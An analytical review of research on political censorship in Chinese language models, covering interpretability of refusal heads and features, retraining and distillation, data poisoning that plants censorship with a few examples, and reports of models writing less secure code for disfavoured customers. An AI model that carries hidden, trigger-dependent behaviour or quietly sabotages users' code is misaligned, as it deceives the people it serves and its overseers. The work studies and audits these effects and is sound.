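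Of 518 groups of prompts, the one on politically sensitive Chinese topics differed most between Qwen's base and chat versions, with a z-score of 4.3 by distance and 5.0 by angle. Prompts on neighbouring subjects that shouldn't trigger censorship scored slightly below average. In the same comparison of Llama 2's base and chat versions, the sensitive Chinese group also scored below average, so the difference in Qwen doesn't seem to be a general result of turning a base model into an assistant.

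The signal is still modest. Eight models with deliberately planted behaviours had z-scores between 7 and 205 by angle. An early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored only 1.8 by distance and 0.9 by angle on the sensitive Chinese topics.

A weak signal could mean that post-training changed little, or that the method missed some of the change. It measures activations before the model starts to answer, so it could miss official framing that develops over several paragraphs. If the everyday prompts included some questions about Chinese politics, the base model would have learned part of the censorship from them.

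Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim to show that Alibaba installed the behaviour deliberately, since comparing base and chat models can't establish intent. The score also doesn't show what changed, because a model that had lost its knowledge of the Tiananmen killings and one that had learned to withhold it could both differ from their base models on the same prompts.

### The trigger head in Qwen3-8B

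*How Alignment Routes* appeared in April 2026, and Frank later revised it. The paper looks for the components that lead a model to refuse when it recognizes a subject. Its main candidates are attention heads, which move information from one word's activations to another's. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

Frank used 120 pairs of sensitive and control questions. For each pair, Frank had the model begin an answer to the control question, then measured how unlikely the model found those same words after the sensitive question. This measure is called loss, and a higher loss means a less likely answer. Frank then swapped one head's activations between the two questions and calculated

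necessity = [L(s) − L(s with the head's activations from c)] / [L(s) − L(c)]

where L is the loss, s is the sensitive question and c is the control. Sufficiency is the reverse: how much the loss on the control question rises when the head's activations come from the sensitive question, divided by the same gap.

The strongest candidate for a trigger was one head in layer 17, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. If the loss were 3.000 after the sensitive question and 1.000 after the control, swapping this head's activations would lower the first to 2.977 or raise the second to 1.007. The effect is tiny but unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random sign reversals gave as strong a combined result. But Frank tested only ten heads this way, so one of the other 1,142 could be a stronger trigger.

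The trigger head attends mainly to the politically relevant word in a sensitive question and to punctuation in a matched control. When Frank disabled it, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to refusal and the sixth contributed more. Frank calls the later heads amplifiers because they strengthen a signal that starts earlier. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, disabling the trigger head reduced the later signal by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

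This measure does not separate the subject of a question from the model's policy on that subject. Even a model that never censors anything is unlikely to respond to a question about Tiananmen with an answer about Kent State. A head that only passes on which event the question is about could therefore score well on the swapping test without helping to cause a refusal. Qwen3-8B also refused very few of these questions, so for most pairs there was no refusal to explain.

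Frank has better evidence on behaviour from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, tested on harmful requests. Human raters counted refusals after Frank changed different groups of heads.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The trigger head | 32 |
| Five heads in the trigger's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier selection of 26 heads | 14 |

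Changing the trigger head alone made almost no difference, but changing ten heads across several layers stopped most refusals. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, disabling the trigger weakened later heads, but changing all the selected groups together reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. An intervention can therefore affect later heads without changing the model's answer.

A single head may still be able to start a refusal. Phi-4-mini refused none of the 120 harmful requests that Frank wrote in a letter-substitution cipher. When Frank replaced the trigger head's activations with those from the uncoded requests, the model refused 58, by an automatic count that no human checked. The trigger may be one of several routes to refusal, which would explain why switching it on can cause a refusal even though switching it off doesn't prevent one. The same test with political questions on Qwen3-8B produced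 no refusals, even when Frank restored ten heads, but Qwen rarely refused those questions in the first place.

### A feature for Communist Party alignment

Frank had to choose the sensitive questions before looking for the mechanism. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* instead searches for differences between two models without labelled examples of what to find. A crosscoder describes both models' activations as combinations of directions called features, drawn from a shared dictionary. The version in this study reserves some features for each model and doesn't use them to describe the other.

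The researchers trained it on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, half from web text and half from chats. One of Qwen's reserved features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen give a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square instead of refusing, and amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda. Across 30 prompts, an AI judge found that changing this feature moved Qwen's answers towards or away from the Party's narratives while keeping them coherent. Using the feature on Llama had almost no effect.

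Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) found the Party feature in all five training runs. Narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and China's "debt trap" diplomacy appeared in only two or three of the five. Another feature responded to text about Falun Gong, but changing it had no consistent effect on the answers.

The researchers' expectations also influenced the search. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers filtered for potentially concerning ones. They already expected political features because of Rager and colleagues' work on forbidden topics. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to combine several meanings. The label "Communist Party alignment" may therefore describe only part of what the feature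 represents.

The study also identified a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Amplifying it made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. So making a model express a view by amplifying a feature doesn't show that the model normally expresses that view. Suppressing the Party feature in Qwen did change its answers, which is better evidence that the feature affects the model's ordinary behaviour.

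The second was a feature for copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce song lyrics, but it mostly invented them. Removing a refusal doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. Qwen's more truthful answer about Tiananmen is therefore evidence that the chat model had kept at least some of the facts, although the researchers rated ideology and coherence rather than counting correct facts.

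As Anthropic acknowledges, none of this establishes whether the Party feature came from pretraining or post-training, since Qwen and Llama differ in both. The researchers found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but this is only partly an independent replication, because DeepSeek made that model by retraining Qwen3-8B's base version on R1's reasoning. The feature could come from the shared base model, or Alibaba's post-training and R1's outputs could each have produced a similar one.

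The obvious next step would be to run the crosscoder on Qwen's base and chat versions. But in early tests of such comparisons, the researchers had trouble isolating features and encountered "mirror features", a problem that earlier studies had also reported. A simpler test would be to check whether the base model already uses the direction found in the chat model when it writes in the style of state media.

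### A small switch or a change throughout the network

Anthropic describes the validated features as acting like switches, whereas Frank found no single attention head with much control over the answer. Both can be right, because a feature is a direction in the model's activations, and many heads and feed-forward blocks (which process each word's activations separately) can each add a little to it. In Qwen3-8B, Frank attributes about 23% of the direct refusal signal to feed-forward blocks on varied questions and about 61% on questions about one topic. A researcher can change the answer by adjusting the combined signal at one layer, even though thousands of weights contribute to it.

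Haselhorst and colleagues found a difference concentrated on certain subjects, but they summed it over the layers, so their score doesn't show where in the network the change occurred. A developer could make small adjustments throughout a model that still affect only questions about Chinese politics.

The redundancy in Qwen3.5-9B's later layers and the results from Phi-4-mini both make it unlikely that a single small component is responsible for censorship. Size may matter too. Frank compared smaller and larger models from the same generation in four families, and the strongest single head always had less effect in the larger model. Cutting out one head would therefore probably do little to remove censorship from a large model. Changing a direction is more promising, as García-Ferrero and colleagues showed with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

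But a change spread through the network doesn't necessarily override what the model learned earlier. Ordinary assistant training affects many layers, yet Du and colleagues found that it barely changed where everyday facts are stored. They also note that earlier researchers had changed what a model states about individual facts by editing a few targeted weights. To find out whether post-training overrode the facts about 1989, researchers therefore need to know whether it damaged the model's memory of them, which the number of changed weights doesn't show.

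There is much less internal evidence about the model's earlier leanings than about its factual knowledge. A truthful answer after a researcher suppresses the Party feature doesn't show what opinions of the government the model would have expressed before post-training. To find out, researchers would need to compare the base model's answers to questions of judgement with the chat model's answers after suppressing the feature. Agreement across many such questions would suggest that the old leaning had survived as well as the facts.

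## What survives retraining and distillation

Suppressing a feature changes a model's answers only while a researcher keeps intervening. Further training changes the weights, so it tests depth differently. If the official line were a thin layer over what the model learned in pretraining, a little retraining should remove it on every subject and in every language. Companies have in effect run this test by retraining Chinese models, some to remove the official line and others only to get a model that wrote good Japanese or knew Islamic law.

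### Retraining R1 to answer

The American search company Perplexity retrained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and released it as R1 1776. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. On the model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. It also reports that the new model reasons as well as R1. In an outside test, Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it censored none of them.

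Microsoft used far more data for its own version. *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where people had reported bias, plus 110,000 safety examples from the published training data of Tulu 3. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Microsoft's tests the model responded to 99.3% of 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. That was 2.2 times as many as R1, so R1 must have responded to about 45%. R1 1776 matched MAI-DS-R1's response rate, but Microsoft rated its answers as less relevant and found that it had become significantly worse at maths problems in Chinese.

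Further training can make R1 discuss nearly everything that DeepSeek had taught it to avoid. This is weaker evidence that R1 already had the facts, because it could have learned them from the new answers. Microsoft's scores don't resolve this, since they measure a reply's relevance, not its accuracy.

The source of Microsoft's training answers is more informative. According to the company's model catalogue, R1 generated the reasoning and final answers for both sets of prompts used to train *MAI-DS-R1*. If nobody gave R1 source material or corrected its output, all the content of the training answers about Tibet came from R1, and retraining only made the model give such answers more reliably. This is plausible because R1 already responded to almost half of the test prompts, so Microsoft could have kept its frank answers and discarded the rest.

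Naseh and colleagues also checked accuracy. They got the original R1 to answer 600 of the censored prompts without changing its weights, then had two OpenAI models compare its answers with R1 1776's. One judge rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a 1989 student leader and a co-author of Charter 08. According to one of the judges, he was neither. His activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but didn't write it.

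AI judges can be wrong about little-known dissidents too. But if the judges are right, R1 had most of the facts before Perplexity retrained it, and the retraining taught it to write like a critic of the Chinese government even when it lacked the facts to do so accurately. An answer from a "decensored" model is therefore a poor guide to which facts the original model had.

### Refusals that returned after compression

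Rager and colleagues also ran their search for forbidden topics on a smaller version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made by retraining the Llama-based R1-70B. The model refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, including Taiwan and censorship, when it was compressed, but none of them when it was uncompressed. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock refusal, while the uncompressed one described the pro-democracy demonstrations.

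The compression, called quantization, stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This saves memory but rounds the weights to fewer possible values. Rager and colleagues don't establish why the refusals came back, but rounding could have caused it by erasing small changes. Suppose Perplexity's training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.504, and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.01. Both values round to 0.50, so compression undoes Perplexity's change. If DeepSeek's earlier training had moved the same weight from 0.46 to 0.50, that larger change would survive.

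General damage from compression is another possible explanation, but it would not easily explain why the compressed model gave DeepSeek's original stock refusal on the original subjects, again without reasoning first. To test the rounding explanation, researchers could compress the 70-billion-parameter models from before and after Perplexity's training and count how many weights become identical in both.

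If rounding is the cause, the official answer stayed in the weights and Perplexity's small adjustments masked it, much as DeepSeek had masked the facts. Training that removes the official line is then open to the same doubt as training that instils it, since the old behaviour might return under untested conditions.

This problem also occurred in deployment. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's API had been serving a compressed version of the model, which was much more censored than the version Perplexity had evaluated. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in 10,030 answers from the same API, so they probably ran their test after the fix.

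### Models retrained for other purposes

Most companies that build on Chinese models aren't trying to change the models' politics. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, identified 19 models that six Japanese companies built from Qwen or DeepSeek models. They tested four of the Qwen derivatives, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models, on 300 questions in Chinese. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help companies meet the national safety requirements.

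| Models | Answers that refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

These rates are a crude measure. Ito and Takaguchi searched for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "as an AI language model", so they missed answers that gave the official line without using such a phrase. Many of the questions also ask for help with something most developers would object to, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence. One of the Llama models refused 21.3% of them, nearly twice as many as derivative C.

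The wording of the answers is better evidence. Derivative C answered a question about Taiwan's democratic movement by citing China's constitution and calling Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". A Japanese company had no reason to teach its model either position, so both probably came from Qwen.

Ito and Takaguchi can't explain why two derivatives lost the official line and two kept it, since all four had further pretraining on Japanese text. One possible cause is that the companies started from different versions of Qwen. Their list of 19 models includes some built on Qwen's base versions and others built on its chat versions. A company that started from a base model and did its own assistant training would have inherited little or none of Alibaba's political post-training. This could also explain why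 Leonard Lin found little or no Chinese censorship when he tested Dolphin models, which other developers had made from Qwen 2 (Willison 2024). To test whether retraining removes the official line, researchers first need to check that the starting model had it.

Colville, Yang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests for *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They work with the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda. They questioned models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models, and found official Chinese framing in at least some answers from all ten. No retraining attempt they examined had removed this framing completely.

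One of the companies was Abeja, a Japanese firm that builds on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked its model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer, it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and said it was inclined to support the official position. When a question about disputed islands used only their Japanese name, Senkaku, the model acknowledged that Japan occupies them, but when the question added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it claimed that they had been Chinese since ancient times.

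NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek V3. It gave a balanced answer in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI said Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Colville and colleagues interpret this as the model reverting to its original training.

They may be right, because most of NurAI's new training examples were presumably spelled correctly, and a habit learned from them could be weaker on unusual text. But chance could produce the same result. If NurAI gave the official answer to this question 30% of the time regardless of spelling, one try with each version would give a balanced answer and then an official one 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). The testers asked a question three times if they doubted the first answer, which is too few to measure the effect of such a small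 difference in wording. NurAI's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't rule out a filter or a hidden instruction either.

Variation between languages is harder to dismiss because Colville and colleagues saw it in several models. On some questions, NurAI gave the official line in English but more balanced answers in Malay and Indonesian. A model built on Qwen3 with support from Singapore's government also repeated official claims in some languages but not others. Similarly, Ozerov found in October 2026 that some retrained Qwen models leaned less towards China than the originals, but that the original lean "can still creep out".

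### Learning from a Chinese model's answers

All the models so far inherited a Chinese developer's weights or, like the smaller R1 1776, had trained on a Chinese model's outputs before someone tried to remove the censorship. Distillation alone passes on only a teacher model's answers, and the student model that trains on them may come from a different company and have different pretraining.

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether censorship carries over in this way and found that overall it did not, according to Albergotti (2026), *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention China. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. When asked about detention camps for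 Uyghurs, the teacher claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT designed the student for financial work, such as pricing options and valuing companies. If the training answers were about finance, the student wasn't trained on DeepSeek's answers about Xinjiang, and its own answers about the camps came from its earlier training. CTGT had expected some censorship to pass to the student anyway, through what Albergotti calls a kind of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that don't express them. The experiment is evidence against a strong effect of this kind in one pair of models, but it isn't evidence that the censorship in V4 Flash is shallow, because the experiment didn't change V4 Flash.

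CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models to banks and other regulated companies. Albergotti reports that such companies are nervous about anything derived from Chinese AI. The models CTGT sells don't currently use Chinese teachers, but a finding that such teachers are safe would give it cheaper options.

The distilled versions of R1 are a larger test, but the results conflict. DeepSeek made six by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and the models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Casademunt and colleagues left a Llama-based version out of their experiments because it lied less. But *Steering the CensorShip* and Rager and colleagues both found many refusals in some of the same models.

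Different prompts probably explain part of the disagreement, and the way the researchers ran the models could explain more of it. In *Steering the CensorShip*, nearly all the distilled models' refusals came when they skipped their reasoning, and some software doesn't let a model skip it. In the tests by Naseh and colleagues, nearly all the censored answers from these models came after some reasoning, as we would expect if the software always started the reasoning. Naseh and colleagues don't report checking whether it did.

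They did show that distillation can easily pass on censorship when the training data include it. They took 1,000 reasoning examples, added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. With ten added answers, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the ten added answers were all the same refusal sentence, it censored 98.5%, probably because one sentence is easier to learn than ten different statements of the official line. The model's scores in maths and science hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would not notice the censorship.

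The student in this experiment was Qwen, a Chinese chat model, which may be why it learned so quickly. Alibaba could already have trained it to give official answers about Taiwan, and the 30 examples may have made it more likely to give them. Repeating the experiment with a Llama or Mistral model would show how much using Qwen sped up the learning. If Aleph Alpha is right about Nvidia's Nemotron model, a tiny share of such examples can be enough to teach a Western model official answers too.

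### Why some models kept the official line

The results are easier to reconcile when we look at what each model started with and what its new training covered.

| Model | Starting weights | New training data | Official line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | R1 | Prompts on about 300 censored topics | Gone in the main test; back in a compressed smaller version |
| MAI-DS-R1 | R1 | R1's own answers on blocked and biased subjects, and safety data | Responds to 99.3% of prompts; accuracy not measured |
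| Japanese derivatives | Qwen, base or chat version | Japanese text | Clear in two of four |
| NurAI | DeepSeek V3 | Islamic scholarship and regional sources | Present, depending on language |
| R1's distilled versions | Qwen or Llama | About 800,000 samples from R1 | Rare or common, depending on the study |
| CTGT's student | Not named | V4 Flash's outputs | Did not carry over |

Retraining removed most of the official line when the new data addressed it directly, but often left it in place when the data were about something else. The masking of facts follows the same pattern. Later training seems to change mainly the behaviour it covers, whichever behaviour came first.

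This counts somewhat against the theory of Ji and colleagues that further training wears away post-training first. If they are right, long training on Japanese text should have removed the official line and left the pretrained knowledge. That apparently didn't happen in derivative D, although there may have been too little Japanese text.

Some of what survives retraining may come from pretraining rather than post-training. Much of what Colville and colleagues found was subtle, such as an answer about China's reputation that puts all criticism under one heading. A model could have learned to write this way from state media in pretraining, as Waight and colleagues showed with Llama 2, and training it to stop refusing probably would not change that. To separate the causes, someone would have to give Qwen's base and chat versions the same retraining and compare how much official framing remained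 in each.

These projects give only an upper limit on how much training data it takes to remove the official line. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts and Microsoft about 350,000 examples, but neither reported the smallest number that would have worked. That number could be far lower, given that honesty training with no political examples recovered many suppressed facts in a small Qwen3 model. Neither company reports retraining R1 on one subject and testing it on another, which would be better evidence of what R1 already knew.

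R1 1776 is even weaker evidence of R1's earlier leaning, because a model trained on thousands of answers critical of Beijing will criticise Beijing whatever its original leaning. Related models that never had R1's full post-training are better evidence. DeepSeek trained V3, R1 and the experimental R1-Zero from the same base model, so all three share the same pretraining. Naseh and colleagues collected prompts that R1 censored, and V3 censored only 13.4% of them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct reasoning and didn't then turn it into a general assistant. Colville and colleagues found almost no official framing in R1-Zero, but some of the most in a revised R1 from May 2025.

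Shared pretraining can't explain differences that large, so most of R1's official line must come from its post-training. R1-Zero may also be the closest available approximation to how R1 would have answered without that training. But Colville and colleagues describe R1-Zero only in general terms and don't give it a score. Its answers could also be neutral because it knows the foreign accounts of an event without favouring them. Comparing how R1-Zero and R1 answer questions that the facts don't settle would test more directly whether post-training changed R1's leaning.

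## Whether the official line spreads beyond its trained topics

A model trained to call Tibet an inseparable part of China may have learned to say so only when asked about Tibet. It may instead have learned to favour China's government on every subject, or governments over their critics in every country. How far the official line spreads helps to tell these possibilities apart, because a narrow rule shouldn't affect what the model says about Kosovo or how well it writes code for an American company.

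However, a model can give the official line beyond its trained topics without having any broader leaning. If it recognises sensitive subjects only loosely, it will also give the official line on subjects that merely resemble the trained ones.

### Staying positive about China

In February 2026 the China Media Project asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. Polls show broadly negative views of China around the world, with some recent improvement. Qwen3's answer left out the negative views and mentioned the improvement, along with renewable energy, foreign investment and poverty reduction.

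The testers wrote the start of Qwen3's reasoning, in which it recalled its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and began a numbered list. Every time they tried this, Qwen3 completed the list with rules to stay positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. When they changed the country to the United States, Kenya or Belgium, it wrote rules to stay neutral. For a question about China's human rights reputation, Qwen3 added a rule against mentioning Western countries or their standards. For questions about other countries' human rights, it wrote rules to include both good and bad points.

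As with R1's list of forbidden topics, a seeded list may be only a plausible continuation of the seed. Comparing countries doesn't remove this objection, since Qwen3's training data could include claims that Chinese chatbots praise China but no similar claims about Belgium. The list probably also shapes the answer that follows it. A more convincing test would be to ask about all four countries without a seed and compare how much criticism each answer contains.

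If the contrast held up, it would be evidence of a leaning towards China, because a question about reputation needn't involve any censored event. A detector that added praise at every mention of China would produce the same answers, but a trigger that broad is hard to distinguish from a leaning. The leaning could still come from state media in the pretraining data. The neutral rules for other countries are evidence against a general preference for governments over their critics.

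### Kosovo as Chinese territory

In the May 2026 study of Qwen3.5-9B's base and chat versions, the chat version described Kosovo as part of China's territory when asked about it, and gave a similar answer about Catalonia.

A model that had learned to oppose separatism in general would have assigned Kosovo to Serbia and Catalonia to Spain. That would have been closer to Beijing's position, since China doesn't recognise Kosovo's independence. Qwen seems instead to have reused an answer it learned for places such as Taiwan and Tibet, with the name changed. Questions about disputed regions are probably similar enough to the training examples to trigger that answer, which mentions China because the examples did.

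The study also included 50 political questions about other countries, matched to sensitive Chinese ones, and most of the answers were factual. So the detector is imprecise, but politics in general doesn't trigger it.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar boundary in DeepSeek-R1. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a mostly Western set of models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, but not on 100 about sensitive American ones. A version hosted by Amazon didn't differ on the Chinese questions either. Other researchers have found censorship in R1's weights, so how a service runs the model may matter a good deal.

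Neither result rules out a broad leaning toward state authority, because a model can describe a foreign crackdown accurately and still approve of it. Researchers could test for this leaning by describing a crackdown in an invented country with and without words common in official writing about Tibet and Taiwan, such as "separatist" and "reunification". A model that favors state authority should defend the crackdown in both versions, while one that only detects trained topics should answer differently when those words appear.

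### Answers about Australia that turn to China

The broadest test of spread is an April 2026 study by CEIAS, which asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 (no needless mention of China) to 3 (barely addressed the country and resembled official rhetoric). A score of 2 or 3 counted as a failure.

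When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's foreign policy under the Communist Party. DeepSeek V3.2 gave similar answers about human rights in Estonia and press freedom in the United States. Questions about food, geography and education got ordinary answers, except when they concerned Taiwan.

| Model | Ten most affected topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | Other countries' Taiwan policy, English | All questions about Taiwan |
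|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% failed | 83% | 75% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14% | 14% | 86% | 97.5% |

The English figures overstate the spread for Qwen and GLM. A question about Germany's policy on Taiwan is still about Taiwan, one of the most obvious subjects for political training. If that topic is among the ten, as CEIAS implies, it alone accounts for 8.6 of Qwen's 14 percentage points and 4.2 of GLM's 8. Real spillover in English therefore occurred mainly in Kimi and DeepSeek.

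CEIAS found that the models' responses depended on the topic of a question but not on the country's relationship with China. This suggests that the models loosely detect topics rather than take China's side. If they had come to take China's side, they should be harsher about its rivals than about its partners, but they often stopped discussing the country at all. Some of their stock phrases express general principles, such as non-interference in other countries' affairs. But these phrases are standard in Chinese diplomacy, so a model can repeat them without applying the principle to a new case.

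However, the scoring measured only material about China, so it could not have detected a general preference for state authority. An answer that defended Myanmar's generals without mentioning China or using its rhetoric would have scored 0. The models answered each question only once in each language, and the companies hosting them may have added their own instructions.

Ozerov gave models routine tasks in which politics came up only incidentally, and some models still used official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. One was OpenAI's newest image model. OpenAI had no regulatory reason to teach it these terms, so it more likely picked them up from its training data. The international standard for country codes, which many websites copy into their menus, lists Taiwan as a province of China. A Chinese model that uses such a term when filling in a form may have learned it from the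 same lists, so the wording alone is no evidence of political post-training.

### Weaker code for some customers

A more surprising claim is that political cues make Chinese models write less secure code. Developers have no reason to teach an official line on password storage, so this effect, if real, would extend well beyond the political topics they train on.

CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1 attempt 50 programming tasks, pairing each task with 121 descriptions of the customer and running each pair five times. With no customer described, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. An AI judge rated the programs, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that a person had also rated.

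Each of these percentages comes from 250 programs, so the difference is about 20 programs. If we treat the programs as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But with 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, we'd expect a few such gaps even if no description mattered. CrowdStrike also reports significantly weaker code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, and gaps for several censored subjects together are less likely to be chance. The customers also included Islamic State, but CrowdStrike doesn't give that result. If R1's code for Islamic State was equally weak, a general response to controversial groups could explain the pattern.

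CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. The company suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broader harmful effects that nobody intended. R1 may have learned to associate Falun Gong and Uyghurs with bad things, and this may have affected its code. The training's effects would then have spread from political answers to programming, but they would still depend on the names of sensitive groups and wouldn't require a general leaning towards the Chinese state.

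Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (June 2026) comes closest to a replication. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities when its instructions said the code was for a US federal agency. Two other Chinese models produced 20% and 5% more, Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 18% fewer.

These figures are uncertain. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, because the models refused so many requests. That is about 200 scored runs per model, spread over many tasks and customers, so the 130% may be based on very few programs. If a model refuses some customers more often than others, the mix of programs left to compare also differs between customers.

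Booz Allen's other test paired requests about China with similar ones about Russia, such as requests for tools to help a US agency detect each country's hackers. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models refused every request about China and accepted every one about Russia, but its chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the China-related tasks. Even a weaker version of this pattern would suggest that the subject of China triggers the refusals, rather than the work for the US government.

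One reply resembles the Kosovo mistake. When asked in Chinese to build an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers, Qwen3-Coder responded with the Chinese government's description of Falun Gong as an illegal cult. The request, as Booz Allen summarises it, didn't mention Falun Gong.

### Removing the official line from a coding model

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by the AI company Hirundo. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service for storing secrets, changing only the description of the customer, and then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits. It built 190 apps for each main type of customer and 380 for the neutral comparison. It used smaller groups for a test in which the instructions also asked for secure code.

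Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party and repeated the tests. Antipov (2026) gives the results from before and after the retraining in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*

| Comparison | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: US defence contractor / Chinese defence contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Apps leaking users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group / neutral customer | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
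| Hackable apps when told to write secure code: US defence contractor / neutral customer | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

Hirundo says the retraining used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions. If so, the fact that the gaps closed suggests that the political training and the weaker code may have a common cause. But apps for neutral customers also became safer, with the hackable share falling from 59% to 48% in the test with security instructions. The retraining evidently changed how the model writes code in general, which could have narrowed the gaps by itself. Hirundo could check this by giving the model a similar amount of retraining on subjects unrelated to politics.

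Hirundo also chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the effect may not hold for the others. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer in at least one further comparison. Hirundo interprets this as a sign that the type of organisation now matters, not its country. The company acknowledges that it can't tell whether the original gaps were deliberate.

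All three companies could benefit from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity, Booz Allen works for the US government, and Hirundo sells repairs for models like this one. Antipov reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* found no outside replication by 1 November 2026. Uren points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (2026) that the gaps may matter less to anyone deciding whether to use the code than the high failure rate for every customer.

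The 11-point gap between the American and Chinese defence contractors is the most interesting figure for the question of dispositions. A detector for censored topics such as Tibet or Falun Gong can't easily explain it, because an American contractor isn't a censored topic and both customers work in defence. If the gap appeared on other tasks too, it would be some evidence of a broader leaning. Adding French and Indian contractors would help show what kind. If the code were equally weak for all three non-Chinese contractors, that would suggest the model favours Chinese customers. Weak code for only the American contractor would suggest a bias against the United States.
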